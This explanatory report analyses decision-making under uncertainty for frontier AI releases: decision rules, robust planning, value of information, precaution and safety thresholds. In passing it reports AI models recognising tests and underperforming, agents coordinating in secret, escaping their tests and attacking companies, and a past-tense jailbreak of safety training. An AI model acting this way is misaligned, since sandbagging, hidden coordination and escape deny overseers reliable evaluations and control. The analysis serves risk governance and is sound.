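Enormous losses with tiny probabilities cause a different problem. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) considers the release of a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which seems far too many for one product. Adding the 10¹⁶ people who might live in future, by one of Bostrom's estimates, raises the expected toll to ten billion, more than everyone alive. With stakes that large, almost any possibility of disaster outweighs every ordinary benefit, and taking such calculations literally would stop people from crossing the street. Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 seriously but will not call the release wrong on that basis alone.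 The averaging argument does not help here either, because nobody survives an extinction to make up the loss on later decisions.

### Worst cases and regrets

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule that uses no probabilities. The decision-maker compares the worst result of each action and chooses the action whose worst result is least bad, which here means holding. The rule makes sense against an intelligent opponent, who will try to bring about whichever case does the most harm. Criminals looking for a way into a hospital are such an opponent, but the outcome of a release also depends on many things that no opponent controls, such as how fast an AI model's abilities grow.

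The rule's weakness is that it ignores how likely the worst case is. Even if the chance of the severe case were one in a billion, the company would still give up 90 points in the benign case to save 480 in the severe one. In the 1940s, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They reported that this was very unlikely but recommended further work, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. Wald's rule would have forbidden the test. Scientists now know that ignition was impossible, but Häggström points out that those in charge did not know it then.

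The rule is meant for cautious people, but the action it favours can also depend on which disasters they have thought of. In a fourth possible case, a careless rival releases a similar model and defenders need the company's own model to protect themselves. If immediate release scores −200 in that case, staged release −150 and holding −300, staged release then has the best worst result.

Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed choosing the action with the smallest maximum regret instead. Regret is the gap between an action's payoff and the best payoff available in the same case. In the severe case, the best payoff is −20, so immediate release has a regret of 480 and staged release a regret of 80. In the benign case, holding has a regret of 90. Staged release has the smallest maximum regret, so the rule selects it. The rule counts missed benefits as well as damage, which suits an official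 who must answer for either kind of mistake.

But adding an option that the company rejects can change the result. Suppose that the company could also delete the model, which scores zero in every case. The best result in the severe case rises from −20 to zero, so the largest regret from staged release rises to 100. Deletion also has a largest regret of 100, because it gives up the whole benefit in the benign case. The largest regret from holding the model back is still 90, which is now the lowest of the available actions. It is hard to see why being able to delete the model, an option the company rejects, should make it hold back a model that it would otherwise have given to partners.

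In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise that uses a range of probabilities. The decision-maker works out each action's lowest expected value within the range and chooses the action with the highest of these. If the severe case has a chance between 0.1% and 20%, the lowest values are −26 for immediate release, 34 for staged release and 4 for holding, so the decision-maker chooses staged release. If one more expert's estimate extends the range to 50%, staged release falls to −17 and holding, at −5, becomes the choice. The rule therefore moves the dispute from what the probability is to whose probabilities are worth including. This is still an improvement, because it is easier to agree that a figure is credible than that it is correct.

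### Testing an action against many futures

Analysts usually predict what will happen and then choose the best action for that prediction. Mengesha argues that under deep uncertainty this leads either to gridlock, because people cannot agree on the prediction, or to a plan that fails when the prediction is wrong. In robust decision making, a method closely associated with RAND, analysts instead start with an action and look for the conditions under which it fails.

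1. **Propose an action.** The company proposes a staged release. It also has to say what would count as failure, and chooses "a lower expected value than holding".
2. **Run it through many futures.** A computer draws 10,000 futures in which the chance of the severe case lies anywhere from 0 to 20%, and the loss from a staged release in that case lies between 100 and 500 points. A loss of 500 would mean that partners leaked the model at once and the staging achieved nothing.
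3. **Find where it fails.** Staged release fails in about 1,800 of the futures. In every one of them, the severe case has a chance above 10% and costs at least 248 points.
4. **Revise it.** The company keeps the model on its own servers and prepares to cut off any partner within minutes. Suppose that this costs 5 points in the benign and troublesome cases but limits the severe loss to 200. The revised action beats holding in every future in the range.

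The company would then repeat the process, for instance by asking what happens if a partner uses the model to build a copy before losing access. An analyst can find the failures on a graph when there are only two uncertain quantities, but with 20, analysts use algorithms such as the Patient Rule Induction Method. This algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims off a thin slice where failures are rare, until failures are common in the region that remains.

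The 1,800 failures are useful because they help people who disagree about probabilities find questions they can check. Two people who put the chance of the severe case at 1% and 15% will not settle that difference soon, but they can both check whether partners could leak the model. The failures do not mean that the action has an 18% chance of failing, because nobody has claimed that the 10,000 futures are equally likely.

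Staged release is robust, but if the severe case really has a 2% chance, its expected value is 17.4 points lower than that of immediate release. The analysts also choose the range and the definition of failure. If the company had defined failure as doing worse than immediate release, staged release would have failed whenever the severe case was very unlikely. All 10,000 futures come from one model, so the method cannot reveal a kind of failure that the model leaves out.

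The best-developed of the few applications to AI policy is RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), which describes work by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves on when to allow self-driving cars. They simulated 500 futures that differed in how quickly people adopt the cars, how quickly the cars improve and how safe ordinary driving becomes. Introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures, and in the near term in most of them. In one comparison, allowing sales in 2020 of cars that are 10% safer than the average driver saved 1.1 million American lives by 2070, while waiting until 2040 for nearly perfect cars saved 580,000. The cars in the model get safer by learning from driving, so keeping them off the road also holds back their improvement.

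The result held in all 500 futures, but every future assumed that an early car is safer than a human driver and improves with use. A single crash also harms only a few people, and regulators can take the cars off the road. None of those futures covers a case like a frontier model causing a disaster in its first month. Even for cars, Kalra recommended something between releasing at once and waiting for near-perfection, because one widely publicised crash could turn the public against the whole industry. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), the study's online tool, lets people enter their own assumptions.

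For frontier AI, there seems to be no completed analysis of this kind. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap* recommends the method but does not carry it out. A proposal from the same year, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, suggests a shared software model that policy groups could adapt, and its author knew of nobody doing such work for AI governance. The author also warns that if every think tank tested its plans on the same model, they would all be unprepared for the same surprises. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, pursue a similar aim for US policy towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. They want the government to prioritise measures that prevent strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and to keep its long-term options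 open, rather than race towards AGI or restrict progress.

### Plans that change with events

In dynamic adaptive planning, a company starts with an action it finds acceptable and decides in advance what would make it change course. It picks signposts, which are facts to monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which it will make a prepared change. For example, the flaw-finding company could plan to widen access once most hospitals install urgent fixes within a week, and to cut off all partners if one of them leaks the model.

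The company can calculate the value of this flexibility. Suppose that in the benign case it notices after a few months that little is going wrong and opens the model to everyone, which raises the payoff of the staged release from 70 to 85. Staged release then becomes the better choice once the probability of the severe case exceeds about 3%, instead of 6%. The improvement is worthless if the company never widens access, or if the signpost wrongly indicates that all is well.

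Good signposts are hard to find. A signpost sensitive enough to catch every danger will also raise false alarms, and people stop responding after several of those. People also try to hide many informative facts, such as a rival's progress or a state's plans for a cyberattack. By the time these facts become public, only the most expensive response may still be possible.

Existing policies for AI contain triggers, but most of them are narrow. Mengesha finds that the large companies have clear internal triggers, based on what their own models can do, but few signposts outside the company. A company might, for instance, have no prepared response to growing psychological harm among vulnerable users, or to a model that has copied itself out of the company's control but cannot improve itself. Kolt and colleagues found a related gap in law. They reviewed four governance frameworks from the United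 States, China and the European Union, and all had ways to change, but none specified what information should prompt a change. They do not consider this entirely a defect, because rules that try to foresee every contingency will miss some.

That defence is reasonable for a law meant to last decades, but weaker for a company's promise about its own conduct. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This is a trigger of sorts, but in arguing for continuing, he does not specify what evidence would produce that belief. Lifland is more specific about the order of events. He recommends a pause, after which the United States would resume research only if talks with China failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. People would still disagree about when the talks had failed.

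### The precautionary principle

Environmental law offers a different approach to disputed dangers. The precautionary principle has many versions, and much of the argument about it comes from mixing them up. In its weak form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, the principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In its strong form, it shifts the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to start a potentially dangerous activity must first show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, comes close to this.

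Hardly anyone objects to the weak form of the precautionary principle, but it would leave much of the company's decision open. The company could not ignore the severe case merely because nobody can prove the 2% estimate, but it would still have to decide whether a staged release is enough precaution. Judging which precautions are "cost-effective" would also require the same weighing of benefits that the parties could not agree on.

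The strong form does settle the matter, since it rules out both kinds of release until the company proves its case. Häggström takes a version of this position. He accepts that no activity is free of risk, and would not worry about a catastrophe with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. But he thinks developers must show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model, and that their present tests cannot show this. Testers cannot try every situation, a capable model might deceive them, and they have to use the model before anyone knows whether using it is safe. On his view, the burden of proof therefore amounts to a ban for now.

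The main objection to the strong principle is that delay also harms people. In the comparison of self-driving cars, waiting 20 years leads to 520,000 additional deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* applies the same reasoning to deaths from disease, and adds that a world without AI would still be at risk from wars, pandemics and other new technologies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Anyone who applied the strong principle consistently would also have to demand proof that delay is safe, which nobody could provide either.

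Defenders of precaution answer that only one of the two mistakes can be corrected. A government can end a delay that turns out to be pointless, but it cannot undo an extinction or recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Kolt and colleagues add that the case for strong action can weaken as the evidence improves. Closing borders, for example, works best early in a pandemic, when little is known about the disease, and may achieve nothing once everyone has the facts.

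This reply is convincing for extinction, but it proves less than its defenders often want. Delay can also cause permanent losses, because patients die during it and a lead lost to a rival may never be regained. The strength of the reply also depends on what is being released. It is weak for a self-driving car, stronger for a model on a company's own servers, and strongest for downloadable weights or a system that could resist being switched off. It is consistent to require strict proof for the last group and a lighter test for the others.

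### Stopping or slowing down

Häggström and Amodei both think that AI could end in catastrophe and that nobody knows how near the danger is, but they disagree about what to do. Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In this analogy, Amodei proposes slowing to 50 km/h, while Häggström thinks the only sane course is to stop the car.

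Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, decides that even 50 km/h was too generous and that 85 km/h would be more accurate. He supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from the point where it can no longer stop its AI, so six 14-day waits would give humanity 84 extra days of life. This counts each wait in full, whereas in the simulations research continues during the wait and the gain is smaller. He also rejects Amodei's unwillingness to adopt longer waits until competitors do the same. He argues that a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent it, whatever its competitors do.

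Amodei considered earlier calls for a pause mistaken, because the AI models of 2023 were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He now supports slowing down for two reasons. First, AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026, and he fears that within six to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Second, current models are capable enough to be worth studying, so extra time would be useful. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, and that democratic countries agree on common limits and then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He still opposes stopping development, mainly because he believes others would continue.

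Häggström and Amodei give similar probabilities of disaster. Häggström puts the present risk well into double figures, and he cites a 2023 interview in which Amodei put it at 10% to 25%. They disagree more about what slowing and stopping would achieve, which the payoff table can show if its three actions now stand for racing, slowing and stopping. Häggström doubts that slowing would protect anyone from a superintelligence, so slowing would also score −500 in the severe case. Stopping then has the highest expected value once the chance of disaster passes about 15%. Amodei thinks that if Anthropic stopped, someone less careful could cause the same disaster. In that case stopping scores −500 as well, and slowing has a higher expected value than stopping at any probability of disaster.

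So they could apply the same rule to the same probabilities and still reach opposite conclusions, because they expect different things from a slowdown and from competitors. Evidence could bear on both points. Häggström favours stopping publicly to raise the alarm, which would make stopping more valuable if others followed. He also doubts that China's leaders want to destroy the world any more than America's do. Mengesha describes discouraging evidence from experiments on climate cooperation, in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When they did not know exactly where the danger point lay, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Uncertainty about where the danger lies therefore makes an agreement to stop harder to reach, as well as more important.

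Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei relies more on assertion than argument. Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and Mowshowitz considers the company's best standards badly inadequate. This criticism seems fair. Amodei's belief that others would continue is a reason to expect little from Anthropic stopping alone, but it doesn't show that a slower Anthropic would be safe.

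### What no rule supplies

A decision rule can rank only the actions on the list. Suppose an engineer suggests giving the model to hospitals and software makers first, along with money to fix the problems it finds, and this option scores 75, 45 and −60. It is better than the original staged release in every case, and the company would not have found it by arguing over whether the severe case has a 2% or 6% chance. In disputes about AI, people often compare only full speed and a complete stop, although most proposals lie between the two.

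The payoffs also depend on whose losses someone chooses to count. The table includes harm to the public, but a company can lose no more than it owns. If bankruptcy limits its loss from an immediate release to 100 points, the same as from a staged release, then immediate release has the highest expected value for the company until the chance of disaster reaches 49%. Its analysts could calculate everything correctly and still recommend an option that is terrible for everyone else.

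The choice also depends on the board's attitude to risk. A board that gives losses three times the weight of gains would switch to staged release at a probability of about 2% instead of 6%. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person state a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of AI. His own is 2%. Häggström gives no figure of his own, but warns against applying such a limit to one release at a time. If each new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 of them.

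It also matters whose attitude to risk counts. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's calculations leave out consent. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Requiring consent from every person on Earth would give each a veto and end most large projects, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. No existing institution could hold such a vote, and meanwhile a few company boards and governments are deciding how much risk everyone takes.

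## Deciding whether to wait for more evidence

A board that cannot agree on how dangerous a model is can postpone the decision and run more tests. But delay has drawbacks, and the tests may not change anyone's mind. Decision theorists therefore estimate the value of information, which is how much they expect the evidence to improve the decision. Waiting for the evidence is worthwhile if that value outweighs the drawbacks of delay.

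### What a test is worth

Suppose the company with the flaw-finding model puts the severe case at 6%, the troublesome case at 8% and the benign case at 86%. With the payoffs used earlier, immediate release has an expected value of 57.6 points, staged release 57.4 and holding 8.2, so the first two are practically tied.

If the company could find out which case was true before acting, it would release now in the benign case, stage the release in the troublesome one and hold in the severe one. It doesn't yet know which answer it would get, so it weights the three payoffs by their probabilities:

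0.86 × 100 + 0.08 × 40 + 0.06 × (−20) = 88

Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 88 − 57.6 = 30.4 points. No real test can be worth more, so the company can reject any testing delay that would lose it more than 30.4 points, whatever the test measures.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test raises an alarm in 80% of severe cases and a false alarm in 10% of the others. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of the severe case after each result, then use that probability to choose the best action.

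| Result | Likelihood of this result | Chance of the severe case afterwards | Best action | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 14.2% | 33.8% | Staged release | 10.8 |
| No alarm | 85.8% | 1.4% | Release now | 84.9 |

Weighting the last column by the likelihood of each result gives 74.4 points, so the test is worth about 16.8. About two alarms in three would be false, but the test still pays, because a needless staged release loses far less than an immediate release in the severe case. If each month of delay costs 4 points in benefits that people go without, a four-month test is worth doing and a five-month test is not. (The company may have other reasons to wait, such as a known fault that it needs to repair.)

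The same test is worth much less when the decision is not close. If the severe case has a chance of 2% and the benign case 90%, the test's value falls to 3.9 points. If the test also caught only 20% of severe cases, it would be worth nothing. An alarm would raise the chance of the severe case to about 4%, but the company would switch to a staged release only at about 6%, so the company would release the model whatever the result. Before commissioning a test, a board can ask which result would change its decision. If the board can't name one, the test will only delay the decision.

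A company can also learn without waiting, by releasing the model in stages. In the earlier example of a plan that changes with events, the company opened the model to everyone once little had gone wrong in the limited release, which raised the payoff in the benign case to 85. If the severe case has a 6% probability, that plan has an expected value of 70.3 points without the test, and the test adds only 5.4. So the 16.8-point limit applies only to a company whose other options are fixed. Learning from a limited release doesn't help, though, if the model could cause a disaster in its first week or if the company is publishing weights, which it can never take back.

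### What a clean record shows

Many tests for accidents find none. If each trial has a probability *p* of an accident and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. So after *n* trials without an accident, we can say with 95% confidence only that the accident rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

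After 300 trials without an accident, the accident rate could still be 1%. To rule out a rate of one in a million, a company needs three million accident-free trials. A single accident raises the upper limit on the rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials. The company then needs about 4.7 million trials in total, with no second accident, to reach the same conclusion.

Even a rate of one accident in a million tasks would mean ten disabled hospitals a year if people gave AI agents ten million tasks a year in which an accident could disable a hospital. Trials of such tasks are slow, because each one needs a realistic network and someone to check what the agent did. At 10,000 trials a day, three million would take 300 days. By then the company would probably have a new model, and might have to start counting again. How much of the old record still applies depends on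 how similar the two models are, which the company cannot tell from the record alone.

The rule also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the model will encounter in use, and this assumption can fail badly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes how researchers got past models' safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A million clean trials in the present tense would have provided very little evidence about this weakness.

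### Evidence that tests and safeguards hide

Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that some have underperformed in experiments that measured their abilities. Suppose the company believes its test catches 80% of severe cases, but the test really catches 30% because the model often recognises it. The test is then worth 4.8 points instead of 16.8. After a clean result, the company believes the chance of the severe case is 1.4%, but it is really 4.7%. Repeating the test won't expose the mistake if the model recognises the test every time.

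Other harms are too rare to show up in a small test. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 1,000 people has about a 1% chance of including at least one such case. Among 100 million users, there would be about 1,000 cases. Ordinary benchmarks can also miss much more common faults. In one study that the review describes, language models tuned to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

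Safeguards create a different difficulty, because a safeguard that works prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. In 2025 several developers added protections to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If no attack follows, the protections may have prevented one, or nobody may have been capable of one. The only direct way to find out is to remove the protections. A company can instead count the requests that its filters block, but this leaves out people who never tried because they knew about the filters. It can also measure in a laboratory how much an unprotected model helps volunteers, but not how many people outside would have used that help to kill.

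The better existing safeguards work, the longer anyone waiting for proof of harm will have to wait, and the weaker the case for keeping those safeguards will look in the meantime.

### Questions that science can state but not answer

Nuclear scientists faced the same problem decades ago. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer.

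His best-known example concerns weak radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays doubled the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure regulators then accepted for the public, should raise the rate by half a per cent. To check this directly with 95% confidence, researchers would need eight billion mice. For 60% confidence, they would need 195 million.

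Researchers could use a stronger dose to make the effect easier to see. But Weinberg calculated that even a dose about 30 times as high would require roughly ten million mice, and the researchers would then have to extrapolate from high doses to low ones and from mice to people. AI testers face a similar choice. They can put a model under extreme pressure until it misbehaves often enough to study, but then they have to guess how often it would misbehave under ordinary conditions.

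Weinberg's other example was a catastrophic reactor accident, for which engineers had calculated a yearly probability of about one in ten million per reactor. He pointed out that nobody could check this by running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even if all 1,000 ran that long without an accident, we could conclude only that the yearly rate was below three in ten million per reactor, by the rule of three.

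He thought that science also falls short where the subject is too variable, as when President Kennedy had to predict what Khrushchev would do in the Cuban missile crisis. Forecasts of how a rival company or a foreign government will respond to a pause have the same problem, and a larger sample would not help much. Finally, some apparently scientific disputes depend on what people value, and no experiment can settle those.

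A letter in reply, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, accepted the idea but objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The objection is a good one and matters here, because waiting may be worthwhile only for the second kind. The three million trials fall into a practical category in between, of questions that researchers could answer, but only after the decision is due.

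In Weinberg's account, engineers who lack answers keep working and overdesign, making a part strong enough for the worst conditions they can imagine. An important reason to collect more data is to save the cost of the extra material. A staged release is a similar kind of overdesign. It gives up 30 points in the benign case, and the test is valuable mainly because a clean result lets the company avoid that loss.

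He also described how a dispute can ease without anyone answering the original question. Scientists could not agree on whether the permitted emissions from reactors were harmful, but engineers then learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth as much or less, which left much less to argue about. Similarly, a company that cannot measure how often its agents would misuse internet access can remove that access, but this works only if the agents are still useful without it.

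### Why control comes before knowledge

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge argued that while a technology is young enough to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time they know, control has become slow and expensive (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only once people have built it into products, used it widely and made other things depend on it.

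Applications in health care, finance and education already depend on a small number of AI models. Bengio and colleagues note that fixing a problem after a model's release is difficult partly because the fix disrupts the organisations that rely on the model. A hospital that has reorganised its work around an AI model will resist losing it, even if the evidence against the model is good.

Collingridge put more emphasis on making mistakes easy to correct than on predicting harm. As Genus and Stirling explain, he wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, avoid depending on a few very large units, and choose technologies that still perform acceptably when someone makes a mistake. By this standard, providing access to a model through a company's own servers is much better than releasing downloadable weights, and a hospital that can switch between two suppliers is better off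 than one that can't. Genus and Stirling also point out that people may be able to avoid big mistakes by learning from similar technologies before they know much about the one in question. The dilemma is therefore a strong tendency, but it doesn't always hold.

Amodei's reason for slowing down now rather than in 2023 is that only today's models are worth studying. This assumes there is a period in which people know enough to learn something useful and can still act on it. On this view, slowing down would have yielded almost no valuable information in 2023 but would yield a good deal today. This is plausible, but nobody can tell how long such a period lasts, and a developer who keeps putting this off until models are more informative will notice that the period has ended only afterwards.

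The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may commit themselves to rules that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to risks. The report does not recommend how to resolve the dilemma, because its mandate excludes policy recommendations.

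Rules based on computing power show how early action can go wrong. Some governments decided which models needed extra scrutiny by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers then found they could improve a model considerably by letting it use more computing power each time it answers. Such rules do not count this additional computing power.

Waiting carries an equally concrete danger. The review used evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems did not yet have the ability to escape everyone's control permanently. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were coordinating in secret and attacking another company. This fell far short of a permanent loss of control, so it did not refute the review's conclusion. But a government that had waited for the next annual edition would have learned of the change long after it happened.

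The dilemma of whether to act now or wait is worse for governments than for companies because governments have less information. Developers know how their models did on internal tests and what went wrong in training, and they have stronger models than the public does. A regulator that required a company to disclose what it knows could learn some things this month that it would otherwise wait a year to learn.

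### What better methods can reduce

Weinberg suggested dividing a disputed question into a part that science can settle and a part that it can't. For example, everyone agreed that if all the safety rods in a certain type of reactor failed just as its turbine tripped, disaster would follow unless there were other protections. But experts disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together. Similarly, testers can establish whether an AI model is able to copy its own weights out of a company's network when told to, but not that it will never try to do so unasked.

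The table applies this division to four gaps in the evidence about AI risk.

| What people do not know | What would reduce the ignorance | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Open-ended tasks in place of multiple-choice tests, and outside testers with full access | What it can do with tools and instructions nobody has tried |
| How much it helps an attacker | Trials that compare people working with and without it | How many people will attack, and whom |
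| How often AI causes harm | Compulsory reports of accidents and near misses | The rate for models that do not exist yet |
| How well safeguards hold | Attacks on the whole system, not on one safeguard at a time | Methods of attack that nobody has invented |

The uncertainty in the first row is mostly measurement error. Models can answer multiple-choice questions through shortcuts, which inflates their scores, and a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) may miss faults because it has too little time or access. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. Better tests would quickly reduce much of this error.

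The second row concerns links in a risk model that analysts have estimated but nobody has tested. One trial could replace a guess that affects the whole chain. The third is perhaps the easiest to improve, since many of the incidents have already happened and only need to be reported. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, recommends that policymakers set up reporting by frontier developers. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce such measures, but it is too early to know how well they work.

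Some gaps in AI risk management can be closed without more research. Ziosi and colleagues sort the field's open problems by cause. Some persist because scientists disagree, and some because AI practice conflicts with established risk management. Others persist because organisations have not done what everyone agrees they should do. For example, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A company that delays a release to wait for more evidence makes no progress on such problems unless it also does this work.

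Weinberg recommended answering every scientific question before turning to what remains, provided that the research was reasonably quick and not too expensive. Estimating the value of information can help decide how much time and cost are acceptable. A company choosing between an immediate and a staged release should first pay for evidence that could reverse its choice. A more precise benchmark score may interest the testers without affecting the decision.

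### Acting on partial evidence or preparing for harm

The main argument for acting early is that a measure can stop working while people are still collecting evidence for it, as Kolt and colleagues argued about closing borders in a pandemic. Waiting twice as long also tends to do more than twice the harm. Suppose that AI agents take over 1,000 machines on Monday and double the number every day, and that defenders can clean up at most 50,000. The defenders can still clean up all 32,000 affected machines on Saturday, but not the 64,000 affected on Sunday. If investigators need a full week to work out what is happening, their report will come too late to help, however good it is.

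Early action can also be milder than a ban. Requiring incident reports or placing outside evaluators inside a company costs little if the danger turns out to be small, and it produces the evidence people need for stronger measures. An early rule is much harder to defend if it is expensive, hard to repeal and based on a guess about how AI will develop.

The alternative is to focus less on establishing how dangerous each model is and more on making society able to withstand a dangerous one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they argue that aligning models and keeping them from people who would misuse them cannot be enough. They also expect AI's effects to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by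 the technology. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to treating preservation of the status quo as a goal in itself.

Bengio and colleagues list examples of resilience, such as strengthening power and water systems, building tools that detect AI-generated content, and training institutions to respond to new threats. The payoff table shows why these measures can be attractive when evidence is scarce. Suppose better backups in hospitals and power grids reduced every loss in the severe case by 60%. The expected value of an immediate release would rise from 57.6 to 75.6 points, without anyone having to know which case was true. This gain of 18 points is slightly more than the test was worth. The test would then be worth only about 5 points, because less would depend on its result.

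These figures leave out the cost of the backups and, more seriously, the time they take to install. If slow organisations delay the benefits of AI, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, the same organisations will probably be slow to defend themselves. Criminals and escaped agents can attack before a hospital has reorganised. So a company that relies on resilience may still need to delay a release, to give defenders time rather than to run more tests.

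Kapoor and colleagues plan to gather evidence actively by regularly testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of AI that improves itself. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This is useful evidence about full automation, but it is less reassuring about the speed of research, because AI can accelerate research without writing an acceptable paper alone. METR found that AI probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that this is already happening.

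Much of the disagreement about whether to wait arises because people have different severe cases in mind. Backups and practice can reduce the damage from a month of power cuts, so it makes sense to invest in them before anyone has agreed on the probability. But society could not recover from a permanent loss of control over AI and learn from it. Evidence that arrived with the disaster would be too late to help, so people who want to prevent it have to act on signs that would look weak in any other field. They can at least decide in advance which signs would be enough, before anyone has a reason to explain the results away.

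## Setting thresholds and safety arguments in advance

A company that waits for test results before deciding how much risk is too much will have to decide under pressure from an approaching launch date and close competitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives about weak security months before OpenAI's agents escaped from their tests. The executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. An executive in that position can proceed by deciding that the existing precautions will do for now, without deciding that a break-in is acceptable.

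People still face pressure after writing down a limit in advance, but to give in they must break or rewrite a rule that others can read. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company with no stated limit still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses. Outsiders can't examine that implied limit or notice when it weakens.

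### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards or a halt, such as the ability to guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent. A risk threshold is a likelihood and severity of harm that someone has declared unacceptable in advance. The best-known risk threshold comes from civil aviation, where any single kind of system failure that could destroy an airliner must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight hour.

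Regulators reached that number by working backwards. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an airliner has about 100 kinds of system failure that could be catastrophic. Each can therefore have a hundredth of the total:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

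Nobody could confirm a rate of one failure per billion flight hours by flying, since the rule of three would require three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead use fault trees to combine the measured failure rates of individual parts. AI developers have few such rates, so a risk threshold for AI has to rely on a risk model that contains many expert estimates.

An example with invented figures shows how the two kinds of threshold can work together. A company will accept at most a 1% chance per year that its AI model leads to a mass poisoning. In its risk model, 50 people a year attempt one. Each has a 0.01% chance of success with help from an AI model that scores 40% on a chemistry test, and a 0.05% chance with help from one that scores 60%. The yearly risk is then about 0.5% at the lower score and 2.5% at the higher one. If the risk rises evenly in between, it reaches 1% at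 a score of 45%, so the company sets its capability threshold there. An AI model that scores 60% needs safeguards that stop at least 60% of the would-be poisoners, to bring the yearly risk down from 2.5% to 1%.

Stelling and colleagues want companies to specify how strong their safeguards must be when a model reaches a certain score, and to justify each such pair with a risk model. Most companies publish capability thresholds without the risk threshold behind them. A company can measure a test score in an afternoon, but estimating risk requires figures nobody can measure, such as how many people will attempt a poisoning. Publishing a risk threshold such as the 1% would also reveal how much risk of mass death the company was willing to impose on others, and its lawyers would probably object to that.

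If the number of would-be poisoners doubles, the risk doubles, but a 45% threshold does not change. If the 45% was not derived from a risk threshold, nobody can tell whether it was too high to begin with.

### What the current frameworks require

Most leading developers have published a framework that links test results to safeguards. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4, in force since July, as the latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for models that help people with basic technical training and one for models that could replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage, and the fourth covers the automation of research.

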